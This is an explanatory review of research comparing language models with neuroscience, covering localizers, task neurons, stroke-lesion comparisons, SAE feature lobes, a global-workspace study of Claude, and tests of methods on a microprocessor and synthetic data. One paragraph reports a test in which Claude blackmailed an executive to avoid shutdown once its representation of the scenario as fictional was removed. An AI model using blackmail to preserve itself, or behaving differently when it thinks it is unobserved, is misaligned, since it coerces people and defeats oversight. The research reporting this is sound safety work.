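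*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* used objects that look like animals to separate appearance from category. The front part of the high-level visual cortex groups these objects with animals, but standard networks do not. A network further trained to treat them as animals had an RSA correlation of 0.18 with this region, compared with 0.08 for the standard network and 0.11 for one trained to treat them as objects. All three correlations are low, but the comparison identifies a feature that the standard network lacked.

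*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) measured how similarly brains and image networks change along many such properties, with lower scores for better matches. The distinction between animate and inanimate things scored 0.39, and the other five main properties scored between 0.52 and 0.72. Whether something can be held or ridden, and whether it is made of metal, scored about 0.73, so not all abstract properties matched well.

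## Are features organised into specialised regions or a shared workspace?

Even if brains and networks share some features, they may arrange them differently. In the brain, neurons with related jobs often sit close together, as in the areas of visual cortex that respond mostly to faces or to written words. In a layer of an artificial network, the order of the neurons is arbitrary. If we shuffled them and moved each neuron's weights along with it, the network would behave exactly as before. A "region" of a network therefore has to be defined by something other than position, for example as a set of neurons that related tasks rely on, or a group of features with similar directions.

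Neuroscientists also have a theory that specialised regions exchange information through a shared workspace that many of them can read. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in Claude models.

### Finding a region by what it does

The exact location of the language areas varies from brain to brain, so researchers define them by their responses, using a functional localizer. They record activity in two conditions, one that engages the ability of interest and one that doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. They then select the places that respond more strongly to the first condition and test those places on new material.

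To find the brain regions for thinking about other minds, neuroscientists compare stories in which someone has a false belief with stories about a photograph that contains false information. Both involve a false representation, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) adds that very different materials, such as economic games, activate the same regions in people, which makes it less likely that these regions respond only to one kind of story.

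In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the language localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded the output of every layer. They treated each number in a layer's output as a unit, so a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. These units are coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. They ranked the units by how reliably each was more active for sentences than for made-up strings, and took up to the top 1% as the model's language network.

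This method would select some units even if none of the 131,072 distinguished sentences from made-up words. In that case, noise alone would make about 1,300 of them look selective at the 1% level, which is as many as the team selected. Testing the selected units on new stimuli guards against this. They responded most to sentences and much less to equations and computer code, as the brain's language areas do. Randomly chosen units showed a different pattern.

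After its top 1% of language units were ablated, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after the same number of random units were ablated. Across ten models, ablating 0.125% of the units (164 in the Llama example) lowered scores on language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

The localizers for other abilities worked less well. Ablating units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic selectively impaired mathematical reasoning in only three of ten models, and the equivalent ablation for false beliefs had a selective effect in four. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can still do arithmetic and reason about other minds, but a model without its language units could no longer understand any question put to it in words.

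### Does the localizer find the right units?

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offers a more mundane explanation for the damage, that the localizer had selected outlier neurons. If most units have values around 1 and a few are always around 50, setting one of those few to zero changes the layer's output enormously, which could ruin the model's text whatever the unit does. Ablating random units wouldn't rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers.

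Some of the original researchers raised further doubts in a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). They added a second control, ablating the units that were least active during the task. This sometimes did more harm than ablating the units the localizer had chosen. Ablating units from the mathematics localizer also often impaired reasoning about minds more than ablating units from the localizer for minds did. The follow-up tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters, so small models can't be the whole explanation.

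A localizer measures which units respond to something, but the model may not need those units to produce its answer. Selecting units by their effect on the answer would be better.

### Which neurons do 46 tasks share?

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this for 46 tasks in four families: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each family corresponds to a different network in the human brain. For every task, the team wrote pairs of problems that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each MLP neuron's contribution with attribution patching:

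contribution ≈ (activation on the altered problem − activation on the original) × slope

The slope is the rate at which the model's preference between the two answers changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation rises from 2.0 to 3.5 and the slope is 0.2, its estimated contribution is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The formula treats the network as if it were linear, but it estimates every neuron's contribution at once, so the researchers don't have to rerun the model for each one.

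They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Overlap is the number of neurons kept for both tasks divided by the number kept for at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same family and 3.0% for tasks in different families. If each task had 1,000 neurons, these averages would mean about 229 and 58 shared neurons. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its groups largely matched the four families.

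The families do share some neurons, however. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons out of a million would have only about one in common, so an overlap of 58 is far more than expected by chance. Part of the excess may arise because the important neurons for all four families are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

Han and colleagues checked the estimates by replacing the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the altered problem and measuring accuracy on every other task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy.

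| Family whose neurons the team replaced | Loss on other tasks in the family | Loss on tasks in other families |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The language result looks like the opposite of AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding, since here the models made grammatical errors but could still reason. The two teams chose their units differently, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. Han and colleagues used sentence pairs to find neurons that distinguish "the key is" from "the keys are". A neuron that is equally necessary for both sentences has the same activation in both, so its estimated contribution is zero. The method can therefore miss neurons required to process the question at all, even when it finds those that determine a particular answer.

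The neurons may respond only to topic, since tasks in one family also share vocabulary. Physical problems, for instance, mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues answer that GPT-2, which represents such words but can't solve the reasoning problems, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. They also found that similar wording did not fully account for the overlap. The GPT-2 comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other models, and may represent the topics more crudely.

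One proposal for why brains have specialised regions is that specialisation saves energy, because only a few neurons have to be active for a given task. Training does not penalise a language model for having many active neurons. If the modules in the study are real, specialisation can develop without a need to save energy, though that need may still have contributed to it in the brain.

### Damaged models and stroke patients

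Han and colleagues took their four families from brain imaging but did not compare the models with any particular brain. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison using lesion-symptom mapping, which relates the location of brain damage to the mistakes patients make. Its framework, BLUM, uses data from 410 people as an outside reference for the effects of damaging a language model.

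An outside reference is attractive because internal measures can mislead, as when SAEs on random networks received good interpretability scores. It also lets researchers compare the kinds of errors damage causes, not just whether damage makes a model worse. For example, calling a cat a "dog" is a different mistake from calling it a "tat", and the two tend to follow damage to different parts of the brain.

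A related experiment imitated such errors by damaging LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes both pictures and text, and giving it the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which patients name pictures. The researchers added random noise to the model's weights, varying the strength of the noise, the share of a layer's neurons it affected (from 10% to 100%) and which of the 40 layers they damaged. They then sorted the model's wrong answers into the categories used for patients.

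With this many settings, some damaged models will match patients by chance. Combining ten proportions of neurons, 40 layers and five strengths of noise, for example, would give 2,000 models to compare with each patient. To be convincing, a matching model would have to predict the patient's errors on a test that wasn't used to choose it.

A stroke also destroys neighbouring tissue, but the units in a layer aren't arranged in space. A language model produces tokens rather than speech, so when it writes "tat" for "cat", the cause can hardly be the same as when a patient says it. Similar errors can be evidence that a kind of damage has a similar effect in both systems, but they don't show that a layer corresponds to a brain region.

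### Lobes of features

Researchers can look for regions among SAE features without choosing any tasks. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether features active in the same texts also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of the about 16,000 features in a middle-layer SAE were active in each block of 256 tokens.

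The measure of joint activity that worked best was the phi coefficient, a correlation for things that are either present or absent:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the four totals)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only one. The four totals are the numbers of blocks with and without each feature. Suppose two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, and both are active in 60. Then φ = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / (100 × 900) = 0.56. If the features were independent, φ would be 0.

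The team used these coefficients to sort the features into groups they called lobes. With two lobes, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

The lobes were defined without using the features' directions. Li and colleagues therefore grouped the features again by direction only, and measured how well one grouping predicted the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction also did 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions.

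These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relation is. With 16,000 features, even a rule that sorted 52% of them correctly would be five standard deviations better than guessing. The comparison with random directions is also a weak test, because nobody expected the directions to be random. When a large dictionary splits one feature for computer code into twenty, the twenty have similar directions and appear in the same documents. Feature splitting may therefore account for some of the lobe structure. The researchers describe the comparison with the brain as playful.

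### The global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A piece of information becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace from which many processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so pieces of information compete to enter it. In the neuronal version of the theory, one interpretation of the input suddenly wins and its activity is amplified, which is called ignition. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory.

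In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a counterpart to the brain's global workspace. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on a smaller and a larger Claude model. They studied access to information and took no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, also says the results don't settle whether models have subjective experience.

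The team started from what a model could say. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts, which gives a table J of average slopes. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores for an activation vector h are

scores = UJh

where U is the table the model itself uses to turn its final residual stream into a score for every token. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes. It assigns to each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, one that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point.

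The averaging is essential because, in a single prompt, a direction may have its largest effect on a word it doesn't belong with. Suppose that a push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts. In only one of them, which asks how many legs the animal has, it also raises "eight" by 2. The average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the direction belongs with "spider".

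There are more tokens than dimensions, so we could build almost any activation vector from enough J-lens directions. The team therefore defined the J-space as the set of vectors we can make by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. This is dictionary learning with a dictionary fixed in advance by the model's vocabulary. Subtracting the closest point in the J-space from an activation vector leaves the part that lies outside the J-space.

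### Does the J-space have the structure of a workspace?

The first structural sign the team looked for was location. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gave mostly noise. From there until shortly before the end, it gave concepts that often persisted for many tokens, and in the last layers it mainly gave the next token. The team regards the middle layers as the workspace.

They then measured its capacity. About 25 J-lens directions were active at a time, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 words were present after it had read the first few, including animals that hadn't appeared yet. The researchers reasonably conclude that the model was representing the category rather than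 remembering 80 items.

To study broadcasting, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to different directions. Layers in the middle band responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones, but no more strongly to the output directions of single neurons than to random ones. The researchers also found attention heads that copy J-space content from one token to later ones. When they ablated the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the leading J-lens tokens survived, compared with 86% when they ablated random heads. Ablating the top heads changed the model's next-token prediction at only 5% of positions.

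The tenfold response is weaker evidence than it seems. A J-lens direction by definition has a large average effect on the final layer, so later layers should respond to it more than to a random direction. The experiment on attention heads is less open to this objection, because ablating them removed content without much affecting the output.

To look for ignition, the researchers mixed the vectors for two country names in varying proportions within sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about the start of the workspace band, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other as the mix shifted. The measurement didn't rely on the J-lens, so it is an independent sign that something changes at this depth. But Gupta and colleagues found similar plateaus and jumps between days of the week in Llama.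 Networks may settle on one of several discrete options in this way whether or not they have a workspace.

### Swapping what is in the workspace

The strongest evidence comes from interventions. When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

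The team also tested whether directions outside the J-space worked just as well. They used a different method to find a vector for each intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside part's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space strengths at their original values, so most of its effect went through the J-space.

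A workspace should also make the same content available to many different operations. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed accordingly. But across four kinds of concept and 16 operations, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and badly for small numbers. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

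Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Breaking lines at a fixed width, which Anthropic had earlier traced to curved representations of the character count, gave a similar result. Numbers were absent from the J-lens while the model was breaking lines, and swapping them had no effect. They appeared when the model was asked for the count, and the swap then changed its answer from 46 to 65.

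Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every token had equally selective effects. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

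The method is useful in safety testing. In a fictional scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 after the team removed the directions for such words. Safety test results can therefore depend partly on whether the model represents the situation as a test.

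### How far does the comparison go?

The J-lens can find only concepts named by a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "dog", "bites" and "man" would look the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. The finding that the workspace consists of words may partly reflect the method, which can look only for words. In people, the workspace also contains images and other things that are hard to put into words.

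Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole architecture the theory describes. In the brain, the workspace depends on activity that circulates between regions, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once per token. A transformer can also retrieve its representations of earlier tokens, so its workspace doesn't have to retain information as human working memory does. They also didn't identify what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

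Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, to comment on the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. They therefore influenced the tests of their own theory. This probably improved the tests, but it makes replication by people with no stake in the theory or the model more important.

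The theory also requires specialised processors, and the Anthropic team found no clearly separate ones. Han and colleagues' task neurons are possible candidates. They are most common in the middle and late layers, which is also where the J-space operates in Claude. A network could well have both specialised processors and a shared workspace, with separate sets of neurons for arithmetic and social reasoning reading from and writing to the same J-space directions. Neither team tested this, but researchers could do so in an open model by finding the neurons for each family of tasks and measuring whether they respond more strongly to J-lens directions than other neurons in the same layers.

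## Do neuroscience methods work on systems that are already understood?

Nobody knows the correct account of how a language model or a prefrontal cortex works, so it is hard to tell whether a tuning curve, a lesion or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has led to one. In a ground-truth test, researchers apply the method to a system they already understand, without using that knowledge, and then compare the result with what they know. A failure is a reason to distrust the method on harder systems, but a success is weaker evidence that it works on them, because they may lack the property that made it work in the test. Researchers can also compare a method's results with those from random networks or stroke patients, but these comparisons don't supply the right answer.

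### Three games on an old microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports the best-known test of neuroscience methods on a system that is already understood. The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect, in enough detail to simulate all of them. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, so the recordings cover only how they start up.

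Engineers know how this chip works at every scale. To add two stored numbers, for example, it fetches the instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the numbers to an arithmetic circuit and stores the result. The arithmetic circuit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful method should have led towards this description.

The researchers counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, much as one would count a neuron's firing. Some transistors then had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of the five they show is directly connected with brightness. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and the chip's activity vary between stages of a game.

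Pairs of transistors were hardly correlated, but a model that treated 64 of them as independent failed badly. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons, and some hoped this pattern would reveal how neurons interact. Granger causality, which infers that one region influences another if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's, got some connections right. It also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed a real connection when the chip was running the game Pitfall.

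The analysis closest to dictionary learning was non-negative matrix factorization, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a weighted sum of a few patterns. The researchers used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, and a physiologist would be pleased to find their equivalents in a brain, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

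### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording also damaged the transistors one at a time, by holding each one permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when damaged, and 186 stopped only one. Damaging any of the others stopped none of the games. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to label some of the 186 as Donkey Kong transistors and others as Space Invaders transistors, because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program might need.

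A simplified example shows how such a result can happen. Suppose one game has to add 3 and 1 while it starts up, and the other two only have to add 2 and 1. In binary, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01, so the chip has to carry a 1 from the right-hand column. 2 + 1 is 10 + 01, which needs no carrying. If the transistor that passes on the carried 1 stops working, the chip gets 2 instead of 4 for the first sum and still gets 3 for the second. Only the first game fails, but any other program that adds 3 and 1 would fail too, because the transistor is used for carrying and not for that game in particular. For the same reason, a neuron whose ablation harms only one of the tasks in a study need not be specialised for that task.

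Correctly localising a function doesn't explain how it works. In a thought experiment from *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems have damaged video cards. She is right that the card is necessary for video, and producing video is in fact the card's function, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

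### Is a processor a fair substitute for a brain?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor differs from a brain in many ways. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years. Its transistors are all one physical type with three terminals, while neurons come in hundreds of types and typically have far more inputs. Brains can often compensate for damage, but 44% of the chip's transistors are indispensable for every game.

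The transistors in a register, one of the chip's small stores for numbers, can't have a fixed meaning, because the register can hold a score at one moment and a screen position at the next. By contrast, a language model's weights stay the same after training, and later layers always read a given direction in the same way. This makes it possible for its neurons to have stable meanings but doesn't guarantee it. Jonas and Kording reply that parts of the brain can also switch their inputs and outputs, and they see little reason to expect the methods to do better there.

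Jonas and Kording agree that better hypotheses would have helped. If they had known the chip contains adders, they could have looked for one. Control over the program would also have helped, since damaging transistors while the chip repeats a single addition is much more informative than damaging them while it starts a whole game. The study is therefore a good argument against collecting a lot of data and hoping a standard analysis will reveal the mechanism. It is a weaker argument against using the same methods to test a specific idea, as Bricken and colleagues did when they suspected that a feature stood for Arabic script.

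### Trained networks as a testing ground

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using trained artificial networks, whose weights no designer chose, as a test system that is more like the brain. Because researchers can record everything in such a network, they can't blame a failed explanation on a region they didn't record from.

The workings of a trained network are mostly unknown, which seems to defeat the purpose. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and may build methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expect. In place of a known answer, she wants a prediction that a new experiment can confirm. She grades the outcome of an analysis on four levels:

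- no interpretable result
- an intuition too vague to act on
- an insight specific enough to suggest an experiment
- an insight that the experiment then confirms

For example, suppose a network recognizes handwritten digits in noisy pictures, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns for the digit and patterns for the type of noise. The analysis reaches the third level, and it reaches the fourth if removing the noise patterns makes the network more accurate. Lindsay and David Bau argued for such tests again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

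Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested lesions in this way on a small network they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. When they silenced one neuron at a time, losing neuron 0 hardly mattered, but when they cut one connection at a time, the most damaging cut was to the connection from neuron 0 to itself.

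Removing part of neuron 0's wiring did more harm than removing the whole neuron. A likely reason is that a neuron that can no longer inhibit itself sends the wrong signal, while a silenced neuron sends none. Single lesions had made neuron 0 look unimportant when it was not.

The researchers therefore removed neurons in many combinations and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in the score when a neuron joins a group of working neurons, over all the orders in which the neurons could join. Suppose a network scores 10 points if either of two neurons works and 0 if neither does. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the score, so both look useless. But whichever neuron joins first adds 10 points and the other adds none, so each has a Shapley value of 5. In the network the researchers studied, neuron 0 was the most important by this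 measure. Sampling 1,000 orders is feasible for a network this small, but would take far more computation for a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested similarity scores in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing brain recordings with activity from artificial networks of known design. They checked whether encoding models and CKA could pick out the right design from several candidates. Success varied a good deal and depended on factors unrelated to the design, such as which pictures the researchers used. The scores were also of limited use for identifying broader architectural features. A high score between a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence that the two have the same architecture.

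### Can SAEs find features that researchers planted?

Researchers can test dictionary learning on data built from features they made up. They generate a set of random directions, add up a few of them at a time with random strengths, and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on only the sums. If the SAE works, the directions it learns should match the original ones.

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones, which nobody could do for a real model. They compared four designs: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka (which orders its features from general to specific), and BatchTopK (which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input).

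| | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Features recovered by the other three designs | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, yet its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. In the more realistic case, where feature frequencies varied widely, all four designs recovered almost only the most common features. All four explained 71% of the variance, so that measure would not have revealed which design had found more features.

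Part of the difficulty is that the data had only 100 dimensions. By a common rule of thumb from compressed sensing, practical decoding of n features with k active takes about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions, which for this test is 2 × 20 × ln(160), or about 200. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the directions could still be found.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic data with more spare dimensions and more structure among the features. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. By the rule of thumb, about 420 dimensions would be needed. Some features occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some tend to occur together. The SAEs had only 4,096 features each, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer features than the models themselves.

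The researchers scored each SAE feature on how well it detected the planted feature it matched best. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. A detector that catches 80 of 100 cases and raises 20 false alarms scores 0.8. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear readout could extract the information.

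Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, reconstructed the data best but matched the planted features poorly. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved, but the features it found matched the planted ones less well. It seems to have used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. This result gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' concern that more powerful methods might find features the language model itself does not use.

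Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the weakness lies in SAEs and their training, because every feature in this data is a direction. The small dictionaries also contribute, since an SAE with too few features does better by mixing several into one. But Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries were the right size, and three of their four designs did much worse.

Results also depend heavily on how sparse the data is. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs generally recover all the features only when the features are extremely sparse. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a different training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 planted features in 128 dimensions, but each data point combined only three of them.

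Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores would reveal a bad dictionary in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained SAEs in which some parts had to keep their random starting values or stay close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because one version required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction the SAE might otherwise learn.

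All the planted features are directions, so these tests can't show how well SAEs would work on features that lie along curves. The data also comes from a formula rather than a network, so no later layer uses the features. Researchers who want to test methods for finding circuits need networks with a planted algorithm. InterpBench, published by Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to implement known algorithms.

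### Marr's three levels

Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and every transistor's activity, but not the description that engineers learn. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio had a way of describing what was missing. In the 1970s they distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

- The computational level covers what problem the system solves. For a language model, that might be naming the month four months after November.
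- The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses. It could turn a circle of months by 120 degrees, or add 11 and 4 and then subtract 12.
- The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as neurons and weights.

Knowing how a system works at one level limits what is plausible at the others. For example, Llama's mistakes on additions of months that go past December are evidence about its algorithm. But one level doesn't fully determine the others, because different algorithms can solve the same problem and different hardware can run the same algorithm.

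In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas and colleagues (2024) want interpretability researchers to use such constraints deliberately. They separate levels of explanation from levels of organisation, such as neurons, circuits and layers, so an account of a single neuron can be about its algorithm and an account of a whole layer can be about its implementation. They also warn that filler terms can hide gaps in an explanation, as when a layer is said to "process" months without any account of how. In a similar framework, also from 2024, He and colleagues link a network's structure, computation and behaviour, and ask researchers to state their assumptions at each level.

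Neuroscientists disagree about whether to work out what a system computes, and by what algorithm, before looking for mechanisms. The microprocessor study supports doing at least some of that work first, because a researcher who expects an adder knows what to look for. That researcher may also find only what they expect, though this is less of a problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### What each kind of evidence establishes

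| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, such as a tuning curve | Activity varies with a property | The unit may follow something else that varies with it, like the transistors tuned to brightness |
| Decoding | The information is present in a form the decoder can use | The system may never use it |
| Ablation | Behaviour changes without the part | The part may do something more basic, like carrying a 1, or other parts may hide its role |
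| Driving a unit | The part can produce an effect | It may never be that active in normal operation |
| Reconstruction of the computation | The proposed steps are enough to produce the behaviour | The system may use other steps that give the same results on the inputs tested |

The ranking is only rough. An ablation on ordinary text can be better evidence than driving a feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the two methods complement each other. The categories also overlap. Jonas and Kording described their interventions as lesions, but holding a transistor on is closer to driving it than to removing it.

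Reconstructing a system tests an explanation only if the reconstruction is built from that explanation. The simulated 6502 runs the games correctly, but it copies every transistor, so someone could build it without knowing what an adder is. Jonas and Kording mention a better standard, which is describing a part accurately enough that an artificial replacement built from the description would do its job.

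Neel Nanda and colleagues came close to this in 2023 with a small transformer that added numbers and kept only the remainder after division by 113. They found that it represented the numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation, a method Llama seems not to use in calculations with months. When they kept only the parts of the network's output that this account predicted, its answers did not get worse.
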